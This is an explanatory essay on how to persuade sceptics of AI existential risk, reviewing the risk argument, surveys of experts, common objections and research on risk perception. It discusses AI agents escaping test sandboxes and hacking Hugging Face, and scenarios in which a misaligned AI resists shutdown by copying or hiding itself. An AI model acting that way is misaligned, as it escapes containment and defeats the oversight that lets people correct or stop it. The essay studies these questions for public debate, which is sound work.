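# Explaining AI risk to sceptics: what persuades people and what evidence changes their minds

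## What is a sceptic of AI risk being asked to believe?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. The idea is about as old as computing, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of it. It became a public controversy in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, reports that experts still disagree widely, with some finding such outcomes implausible and others thinking them likely enough, given the stakes, to deserve attention now.

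A sceptic of AI risk doubts that advanced AI poses a severe danger. Campaigners, researchers and teachers have put much work into changing sceptics' minds, and a smaller group has tried to measure whether this work succeeds. Persuading sceptics is not evidence that the danger is real, since false messages also persuade people.

### The case as a chain of claims

The usual case for severe risk has four parts.

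1. Companies will build AI systems far more capable than today's, able to outperform people at most mental work.
2. Those systems will pursue goals, making plans and adapting when something gets in the way.
3. The goals may differ from what people want.
4. People may be unable to correct or stop the systems once the difference shows.

If all four claims hold, AI systems end up deciding what happens to the world, and people may fare very badly. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments on the subject, publishes a similar four-step version. *Loss of control*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, makes five claims, but the last is that work on the problem is neglected and tractable, which is a reason to act but doesn't make the danger any greater.

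The argument uses "goal" in a weak sense. A self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination in that it plans a route and replans when a road is closed, and the argument requires no more than that. Many listeners have something else in mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that popular accounts often begin with a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its creators. None of the four claims requires consciousness or hatred, so a sceptic can reject that story without rejecting the argument.

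The claim that goals may differ rests on how developers make these systems. They train a modern system by reinforcing outputs that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and what it learns can differ from what they intended. In one experiment that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

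Proponents argue that a capable AI system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist being switched off or corrected, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

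A sceptic can reject the argument at any of these points. One expects the technology to stall, another thinks AI will remain a tool, and a third expects engineers to catch the bad systems in time. *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts doubters by the step they reject while taking the rest as given, with invented labels such as "Fizzlers" and "Solvabilists". One good objection is enough to defeat the argument, so anyone defending it has to defend every step. Even a sound explanation can fail to persuade if it addresses a step the listener already accepts. An hour on how fast AI is improving will do little for someone who agrees that it is but doubts the claim about its goals.

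Outright rejection isn't necessary either, because mild doubts multiply. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the chain round and list four ways humanity could survive: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; people ban the research; powerful systems have goals that leave humanity alone; or people reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Destruction requires all four to fail. If *s* is the chance that each one works, given that those before it have failed, then

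p(doom) = (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × (1 − *s*₃) × (1 − *s*₄)

where p(doom) is the field's half-joking name for a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives each way an even chance gets 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each 10% gets about 66%, and an optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimist's figures unreasonable, and they say openly that their framing moves the burden of proof, since the sceptic now has to explain how humanity will survive instead of picking holes in a story of disaster.

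I'm inclined to treat all such totals with care, as their makers do.

 

Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises. In 2021 he estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 at roughly 5%, and a year later he raised it to above 10%. He also warned that putting probabilities on an argument with many steps invites bias. One reason is that the result depends on how many steps the argument is split into. A cautious reader who gives each of six steps a 70% probability, without finding anything wrong with any of them, ends up at 12%. If the same argument were split into three steps, giving each one 70% would lead to 34%.

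This chain is not the only argument for AI risk, so a sceptic who has rebutted the claim about rogue goals still has others to answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control when people passively cede control, even if no system is working against them. AI Impacts lists nine further arguments, including that people will hand most decisions to AI simply because it decides better.

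A sceptic is mostly being asked to accept a forecast and a causal account of how it would come about, because the evidence so far doesn't settle the question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the available tests and judged loss of control only weakly plausible, but attributed this to immature testing rather than to evidence of low risk. Arguments between specialists are also mostly about causes and forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI and to identify the claims at the root of their disagreements over existential risk. Of these claims, 40.1% were about cause and effect, 25.7% were forecasts, 19.0% were about present facts and 11.1% were about values. The proportions may well differ in other groups, including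 the public.

### Four things a message may change

Suppose a sceptic reads an article and comes away changed. The change could be in any of four things:

- **Belief about probability:** how likely the person thinks a catastrophe is.
- **Concern:** how much the prospect worries them.
- **Salience:** how high they rank it among the problems they care about.
- **Action:** whether they sign, give, vote or change jobs because of it.

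People can agree on how likely an AI catastrophe is but differ in how much they worry about it or prioritise it. Someone who puts the probability at 1% may worry more than someone who puts it at 20%. A person can also believe the whole argument and still treat paying the rent as a higher priority.

People quote studies of one claim about AI risk as if they showed belief in another. For example, agreement that AI extinction risk "should be a global priority" is commonly taken to mean that respondents think extinction is likely, but someone who thinks the chance is 2% can consistently agree. Kestin and Soares (2026) asked about probability and priority separately when they surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Before the talk, 93% agreed with the priority statement and 43% put the probability of catastrophe below 40%,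 so at least a third of respondents must have done both.

The gap between attitudes and action is better documented for other political causes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two large experiments in which AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But their effects on support for the petition and on signing were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't already supported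 the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who had.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI beat professional fundraisers both at changing attitudes and at raising real money. This is compatible with the previous result, because one persuader can be better than another at both tasks even though the best script for changing attitudes is a poor one for raising money. It is safest for anyone explaining AI risk to assume that a shift in a listener's p(doom) does little to predict what the listener will do next.

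### Which audience, and which kind of sceptic

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, found that the general public worries mostly about lost jobs, privacy and loss of control, and that fewer people fear catastrophe. Machine-learning researchers know the systems and have often met the argument before. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares use for comparison, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, but a minority with high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, selection and anchoring (the pull of whatever number a person has just seen) as problems with such surveys, and suggests repeatedly questioning one fixed panel as a partial remedy.

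Lawmakers have to decide whether to act, and that decision doesn't depend only on how likely they think catastrophe is. A lawmaker could think it unlikely and still vote for precautions, or think it likely but see no workable bill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes lawmakers' difficulty as preparing for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are all unusually ambiguous.

Professional forecasters revise their probabilities more often than other people do and by smaller amounts, according to research that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) summarises. They also use finer gradations, while ordinary forecasters favour multiples of ten. A professional's move from 1% to 2% might be a considered change of mind, even though the same move by someone else might be a typing error.

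"AI sceptic" has two nearly opposite meanings. In polls and journalism it often means someone who distrusts AI, such as a person wary of facial recognition. In arguments about existential risk it means someone who doubts the danger. One person can be both. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, for example, argues that a focus on extinction may distract society from the disruption AI is causing today. A headline about growing AI scepticism therefore doesn't show whether more people fear extinction.

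### How to tell whether a message worked

The simplest method is a before-and-after survey, in which researchers ask people a question, give them the message, and ask the question again. They report the difference in percentage points, so a rise from 10% to 15% is five points, although it's also a 50% increase. The weakness is that other things that happen between the two questions could also change people's answers.

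In an invented example, a college asks 400 students for their p(doom) on Monday. On Wednesday it sends a random half of them to a lecture on AI risk and the rest to a lecture on volcanoes. On Thursday the news is full of reports that an AI system has broken into a bank. On Friday the college asks all the students for their p(doom) again.

| Group | Monday average | Friday average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
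| AI risk lecture | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| Volcano lecture (control group) | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

Without the volcano group, the lecturer would credit her lecture with the whole eight-point rise. But the volcano group, who heard nothing about AI from her, rose by five points, presumably because of the news about the bank or because Monday's question set them thinking. Her lecture's estimated effect is therefore three points. If the week's news had been reassuring, a lecture that worked might have looked useless without this comparison.

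The coin toss makes this a randomised experiment. EGAP's methods guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that random assignment allows researchers to read differences between groups as effects of the treatment, plus some random noise. With 200 students in each group, a three-point difference might be little more than noise.

Demand effects arise when people give the answer they think the researcher or speaker hopes for. Even a control group doesn't remove them, because only the students at the AI lecture know what that lecturer hopes for. How much this matters seems to depend on the setting. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude from recent evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that the likely impact is limited and that good design normally deals with it. *Demand effects in survey experiments* tested for the problem in studies with more than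 12,000 participants and found online survey experiments robust to it. Disagreeing is less comfortable in a hall where the speaker is still on stage, even with anonymous polling, and Kestin and Soares list social pressure among the limits of their survey.

Their survey also illustrates self-selection. The attendees chose to come to an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the talks was already around 50%, ten times the researchers' median. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both questionnaires. What changed their minds may not persuade a sceptic who would never have come. Randomising doesn't solve this problem, because an experiment on volunteers still doesn't measure the effect on people who wouldn't volunteer.

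The wording of a question can also spoil a result. In a poll that had readers rate AI Impacts' arguments, one reader thought he was being asked how many points an argument had moved him. The person running the poll meant to ask what probability a reader would hold after seeing only that argument.

None of these methods distinguishes good persuasion from bad. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as changing minds by giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process through deception. Education differs from both because it aims for the learner to understand the argument and the main objections to it, whatever they then conclude. A teacher has succeeded if a student can state the case for AI risk accurately and still rejects it, though a campaigner would count that as a failure. A fabricated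 statistic could raise p(doom) by the same three points as an honest lecture, and a survey that records only p(doom) would not show the difference. To separate them, a researcher has to check the message for accuracy and ask listeners what they understood.

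## What do sceptics doubt, and how can each doubt be answered?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts on which steps of the argument for AI risk they reject and how much of it they have encountered. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections raised in interviews by another researcher, Vael Gates. In the survey, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

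| Statement | Agree (everyone) | Mean, academics | Mean, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
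| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |

Field's summary gives the last figure as 78%. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated.

Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that its risks are overstated and that someone can always turn it off, and they tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems develop drives to preserve themselves and researchers ought to worry about catastrophe. Each view is a set of correlated answers, and many respondents evidently held some of both.

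Field also asked respondents how well they knew technical terms, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with almost any goal to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. In the full results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, 16% knew a little, and 63% had at most heard the name. The summary understates this familiarity by reporting that only 21% had heard of the term.

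### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn a bad AI off, against 41% of the rest. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to believe that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

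The numbers would look the same if worry led people to learn the terms. People who already fear AI are the ones with a reason to read about it and pick up the vocabulary. Safety researchers learn the terms as part of their job, and they could account for much of the gap. The published percentages fit about 86 answers. That would mean about 20 people knew the term "scalable oversight", and three of them trusted the off switch. If the eight or so safety researchers were all among those 20 and none of them trusted it, the figure for everyone else who knew the term would be three in twelve, or 25%. With so few people, the difference between 25% and 41% could easily be chance.

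Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most didn't know the term for the idea, so vocabulary is a poor measure of whether someone has thought about the argument. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about standard machine learning. If the correlation between scepticism and unfamiliarity with safety terms proved that sceptics are ignorant of safety research, this one would also prove that worried people are ignorant of engineering.

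Field ran one small experiment in which each respondent read a randomly chosen passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Five minutes' reading also teaches people little about the subject. A better test would be to teach the concepts to a random half of a group of sceptical researchers and question both halves months later. Without such a test, an explainer who tells a machine-learning professor that she would worry if she had read more is guessing, and will probably annoy her.

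Sceptics' objections need answers whatever causes them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out each argument as numbered premises with counterarguments underneath, which makes the objections easy to look up. An objection to one argument may not answer another. For example, "AI has no drives" doesn't answer the argument that AI could empower some people to bring about a future that everyone else would consider catastrophic.

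### "It is far off, or impossible"

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or whether one is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. AI companies answer that their models will work out the missing steps by designing better models. Newport considers this a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s and that lets them skip the technical details.

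People usually reply that such doubts have done badly lately. Williams (2026) gives several examples in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The length of software task that the best systems complete half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one that July. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. People can now measure self-improvement too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI is helping with the work.

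Williams still counts himself a sceptic of sorts. He separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, and thinks the best sceptical arguments apply only to speed and scale. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, makes a narrower claim than Newport's. In the Korean report *Yann LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, Park (2026) writes that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. A computer can often check the answers in those two fields, which makes it unusually easy to train AI for them. It is still unclear how well the progress will carry over to work that a computer can't check, and whether a doubled rate of improvement will keep rising or run into bottlenecks. By late 2026, sceptics had better grounds to doubt how fast AI would advance than how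 far it could eventually go.

### "We can switch it off"

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed and that such incidents are "totally preventable". On this view, an AI system getting out of control is an engineering fault that engineers can fix. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work, and they don't think it will require a technical breakthrough.

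Proponents of the risk argument reply that instrumental convergence gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, and that a capable system may manage to do so by copying itself elsewhere, hiding what it is doing or becoming so useful that nobody dares to stop it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that control is enough when a system's goals are wrong.

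Even if LeCun is right about the sandboxes, that isn't very reassuring. An off switch only helps if someone notices the problem in time and is willing to act, and the people responsible for these sandboxes worked at one of the leading AI companies. On the other hand, the failure of a badly built sandbox is weak evidence about well-built ones. Nobody yet knows whether containment will improve faster than AI systems do.

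### "It has no drives of its own"

In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, says the public has come to fear systems that "come alive", realise that people are exploiting them and rise up. He calls this complete nonsense. A defender of the risk argument can agree with him, because the argument doesn't rely on that story.

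LeCun's version is harder to answer. He said of the July incident, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." On this view, a program that only carries out instructions has no goals of its own, and whoever instructed it is to blame for any harm it does.

The standard answer is that an agent doesn't need human-like wants to do harm, because instructions are enough. An agent can break into another company's computers during a test, and whether it wanted to makes little difference to the victim. Companies also have a commercial reason to build agents that work for longer with less supervision. Newport objects that OpenAI had added dangerous features and removed restrictions, while millions of developers use ordinary agents every day with minimal trouble.

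Both sides accept that an agent can do damage while pursuing a task someone gave it. They disagree about whether AI systems will develop lasting goals beyond the task, and whether those goals would be bad. AI Impacts lists the second doubt among its counterarguments. A hacking test that got out of hand is weak evidence either way.

### "It learned from us, so it will be safe"

Popular stories about AI risk often feature a machine that obeys an order literally because it doesn't grasp what people care about. A reader commenting on AI Impacts' list thinks this worry has become much less compelling, because today's models get a sophisticated understanding of human motives by learning about the world through human writing, and companies then turn them into assistants. LeCun says in Park's report that developers can also fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

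An AI can understand what people want without wanting it too, as con artists do. Human writing is also full of deceit, ambition and revenge. Companies also train models by reward, which is how the agent in the coin experiment learned to run to the wrong place. AI Impacts makes a related argument about "black boxes". Developers don't understand the mechanisms that training produces, so they can't look inside a system to see which human values it has picked up. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that people have long used and improved biological products, such as yeast, without understanding how they worked.

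Sceptics can fairly cite years of mostly helpful behaviour as some evidence against AI risk. The disagreement is about how far that evidence applies to much more capable systems in situations their training never covered.

### "Society will adapt, as it did before"

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for this doubt. They argue that AI is a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but slowly. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect the economic and social effects to take decades, which would give institutions time to adjust. They favour resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

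AI Futures Project rejects the claims that AI will spread slowly and that its progress faces strict speed limits. AI Impacts presents the argument that events could move so fast that people no longer have time to make real choices. It counters that AI will probably also speed up the ways people take part in decisions.

Slow adoption protects society only from dangers that come through adoption. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were part of a company's own experiment, so the hack didn't depend on other organisations adopting them. This seems to be the weakest point in the comparison with electricity, at least for the risks this argument is about.

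The position has since become more conditional. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example from AI that improves itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will study the prospects for self-improvement and how fast AI spreads. These are the facts the two camps disagree on, so better measurements might bring them closer.

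### "It's hype"

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, says in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) that the industry's talk of slowing down is theatre. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are heading for the stock market, and that a company that is "saving humanity" has a ready-made excuse when it misses its targets. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons, while executives get very rich.

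Sceptics disagree about how to interpret AI companies' warnings. LeCun thinks the warnings are close to the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Newport, after talking to people connected to the companies, has come to believe that their staff mean what they say, which he finds more alarming than cynicism.

A seller's interest is a good reason to give the seller's claim less weight, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some warnings also come from people who aren't sellers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are both deeply concerned, and Jordan concedes that Bengio at least works directly on safety. The objection is stronger against arguments that rest on authority. AI Impacts includes one such argument, based on the probabilities that experts give, and notes the counterargument that no such group of experts has shown any skill at forecasting speculative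 events more than five years ahead.

### Finding the link a person rejects

The first objection a person raises may not be the one that matters most to them. "Just unplug it" comes easily to mind, and people may say it when they really believe that no machine would ever resist.

An explainer can check whether an objection is the real obstacle by asking the sceptic to suppose it had been answered. For example, they might ask, "If unplugging the AI didn't work, would you be worried?" If the answer is no, the off switch isn't the real obstacle. The explainer can then ask how likely each of the four claims in the usual case for AI risk is, assuming the earlier ones are true. Someone who answers 90%, 80%, 2% and 70% ends up with a total of about 1%, mainly because they doubt the third claim. Persuading them that the last claim is certain would only raise the total to 1.4%, while moving the third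 from 2% to 20% would raise it to 10%. The numbers will be rough, but they can still show which claim to discuss.

It also helps to ask sceptics for their crux, a question whose answer would change their mind. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes counterarguments from gaps, which are missing steps that someone may still be able to fill. A listener who says "you haven't shown that" wants evidence, but one who says "that's false" probably has some and should get the chance to present it.

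Searching the argument link by link for a sceptic's doubt works less well when several doubts come together, as they tended to in Field's survey. Someone who pictures AI as a tool may reject the claims about both goals and control, and a good answer to one doubt doesn't change that picture. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say that it is hard to understand one worldview when you are committed to another. It may then be better to discuss the picture itself, and ask what an AI system would have to do before the person stopped calling it a tool.

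A stage is a poor place for any of this. When the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate in 2026, Pinker declined, and Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, agreed with him that such debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. They wrote open letters instead. Those didn't settle the matter either, and Pinker returned to it in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

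### Rebutting a claim, or exposing a bad argument

Sometimes the problem is how a person argues. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) deals with media discussions that give a science denier and a defender of the scientific consensus equal space. Schmid and Betsch had earlier tested what the defender should say.

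They compared two kinds of reply. Suppose a speaker insists that nobody should take a vaccine until it is 100% safe. A *topic rebuttal* gives the facts, here the vaccine's safety record. A *technique rebuttal* points out the flaw in the reasoning, which here is an impossible expectation, since no medical product, not even aspirin, can be 100% safe. The other techniques on their list are fake experts, conspiracy theories, selective evidence, and misrepresentation or false logic.

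Schmid and Betsch ran six online experiments with 1,773 people, five on vaccination and one on climate change. Every participant heard or read a science denier's arguments, and the researchers randomly varied whether and how a defender replied. The denier did the most damage when nobody replied. Each kind of rebuttal reduced the damage by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small effect, and using both worked no better than using one. Schmid and Betsch found no sign of rebuttals backfiring, even among US conservatives or people with little confidence in vaccines. But audiences usually still came away less favourable to vaccination or climate action than before the debate, and the researchers only measured opinions immediately afterwards.

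The results may not transfer well to AI risk. The defenders had settled science behind them, which neither side has on AI catastrophe. Schmid and Betsch also distinguish deniers, who accept only the evidence that suits them, from sceptics, who follow the evidence. Treating an honest doubter as a denier is rude and inaccurate. Finally, they measured the effect on the audience, so the experiments can't show whether a technique rebuttal ever persuades the person being rebutted.

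Both sides make bad arguments. Demanding proof of catastrophe before taking any precaution sets an impossible standard, and so does demanding proof of perfect safety before building anything. Dismissing a warning because "they only say it to sell shares" means judging a claim by its motive. *ai is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, does the same when it suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Marcus (2026) does better in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He first defends Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic employee, against false claims about his career and politics, and then rejects Coxon's warning that humanity might not be here in five years.

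### An invented exchange

Ruth teaches an evening class on technology, and Owen, who repairs lifts, stays behind to object. "If it plays up, you pull the plug," he says. Ruth could answer that there might be copies on other computers, but first she asks whether he would worry if pulling the plug didn't work. Owen says no, because a machine just does its job and then waits, and has no reason to do anything to anybody.

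Ruth stops arguing about the off switch and turns to goals. She tells Owen about the agents that hacked Hugging Face during a test. He blames the people who set the agents hacking and didn't contain them properly, not the agents. Ruth says he may be right, and that LeCun thinks much the same. Owen says he would worry if agents repeatedly broke out while doing routine tasks, such as sorting invoices, when nobody had asked them to break into anything. Ruth tells him she doesn't have a case like that to hand.

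On his way out, Owen adds that it's all talk to push up the share price anyway. Ruth could make a topic rebuttal by naming some worried scientists who have no shares to sell, but she chooses a technique rebuttal. She tells him he is right to discount what a company says about its own product, but that this doesn't settle whether an agent would break out over the invoices. She also thinks a lift engineer would naturally like to believe that machines stay where you put them, but she doesn't say so, because that would also be judging a claim by the motive behind it.

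Owen's p(doom) is probably the same as it was an hour ago. But he has told Ruth what would change it, and she has a week to find out whether anyone has seen that happen.

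## How do people update their views of new technologies?

Experts on a new technology often think the public fears it because they don't understand it, an idea social scientists call the deficit model. On this view, people oppose nuclear power or genetically modified (GM) food out of ignorance and superstition, and would change their minds if they learned the science. The idea spread in the 1980s, when surveys found that Europeans and Americans knew little textbook science, and when scientists and governments feared losing public support for research.

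Many people who explain AI risk also believe in a knowledge deficit, but they think it makes the public too calm. Field, for example, suggests that some researchers doubt the danger because they don't know the safety literature. Social scientists have tested the original claim, that ignorance makes people too fearful, on several technologies, and their results give reason for caution about the reversed claim.

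### Do people who know more approve more?

People who know more about science tend to view it slightly more favourably. In *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. The surveys combined questions about attitudes with a short true-or-false quiz, which included statements such as "lasers work by focusing sound waves". After allowing for age, sex and education, the researchers found an average coefficient of 0.08 between quiz scores and attitudes. Someone who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz (roughly the step from an average scorer to one who beats five people in six) was, on average, more favourable towards science by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

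The relationship between knowledge and attitudes depended on the technology. The coefficient was 0.14 for science in general, about the same for nuclear power, and practically zero for GM food. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to GM food better than general knowledge did, though the published coefficients still add up to only about 0.07.

People who know more about science tend to view it more favourably, but the correlation is weak. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries. None of these surveys can show whether learning about science makes people favourable to it or favourable people learn more.

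Knowledge may also firm up opinions more than it pushes them in one direction. Allum and colleagues describe a 1992 British study in which high levels of knowledge went with both very positive and very negative views of agricultural biotechnology. In another British study, people who knew more science liked science more in general but were less favourable to research on human embryos. A good lecture on AI risk could likewise firm up an audience's opinions without making people more worried on average.

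Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms, shows how easily a survey can mislead about how people's views will change. *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008) reports a December 2006 survey in which 81% of Americans who had heard some or a lot about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of those who had heard little or nothing. Some researchers had inferred from similar polls that support would grow as more people heard about nanotechnology.

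But the people who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about nuclear power, private gun ownership and mad cow disease. Learning about nanotechnology can't plausibly have reduced their worry about mad cow disease. It is much more likely that some people are relaxed about risks in general and also like reading about technology. Kahan said in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) that enthusiasts "tend to learn about new technologies before other people do". Field's survey of AI experts has the same problem in reverse.

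### Dread, unfamiliarity and liking

Facts explain little of why people fear some technologies and not others. From the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Two groups of qualities stood out. Slovic called the first "dread", the feeling that a hazard is uncontrollable and could kill many people at once. The second was unfamiliarity, which meant that the hazard was new, invisible or slow to show its effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, and bicycles on neither. Ordinary people's judgements of risk depended most on dread, while experts' judgements were closer to the expected number of deaths.

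Advanced AI, as campaigners describe it, ought to score high on both dread and unfamiliarity. But the AI that most people have used writes emails and helps with homework, which is neither dreadful nor strange. A speaker and a listener may therefore be judging different hazards, even though both call them AI. People can also dread something imaginary or get used to something deadly, so dread and familiarity are poor guides to probability.

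Slovic also helped to identify the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a thing's risks and benefits by how they feel about it. Someone who likes nuclear power tends to think it both safer and more useful than someone who dislikes it does, yet a powerful technology could easily be both very useful and very dangerous. In experiments published in 2000, Slovic, Melissa Finucane and two colleagues found that the negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger when people had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on feelings rather than analysis.

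Respondents to the 2006 survey on nanotechnology said how good or bad the technology made them feel. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues' *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* reports that these feelings predicted people's views of the risks better than their knowledge, education, politics or trust in government did. All the other factors together explained 18% of the variation in those views, and adding feelings raised this to 29%. Since people answered both questions in one sitting, some may have felt bad about nanotechnology because they had judged it dangerous, rather than the other way round.

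The usual case for AI risk goes against this habit of mind. To accept it, people have to believe that AI systems will become extraordinarily capable, which sounds like praise, and that this capability is why they could be dangerous. A listener who enjoys using a chatbot, or has just heard that AI will cure diseases, may find the danger harder to believe.

### A balanced text that divided its readers

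In an experiment within the same 2006 survey, Kahan and colleagues tested what happens when people who know little about a technology read a fair account of it. They published a shorter report of the experiment as *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009).

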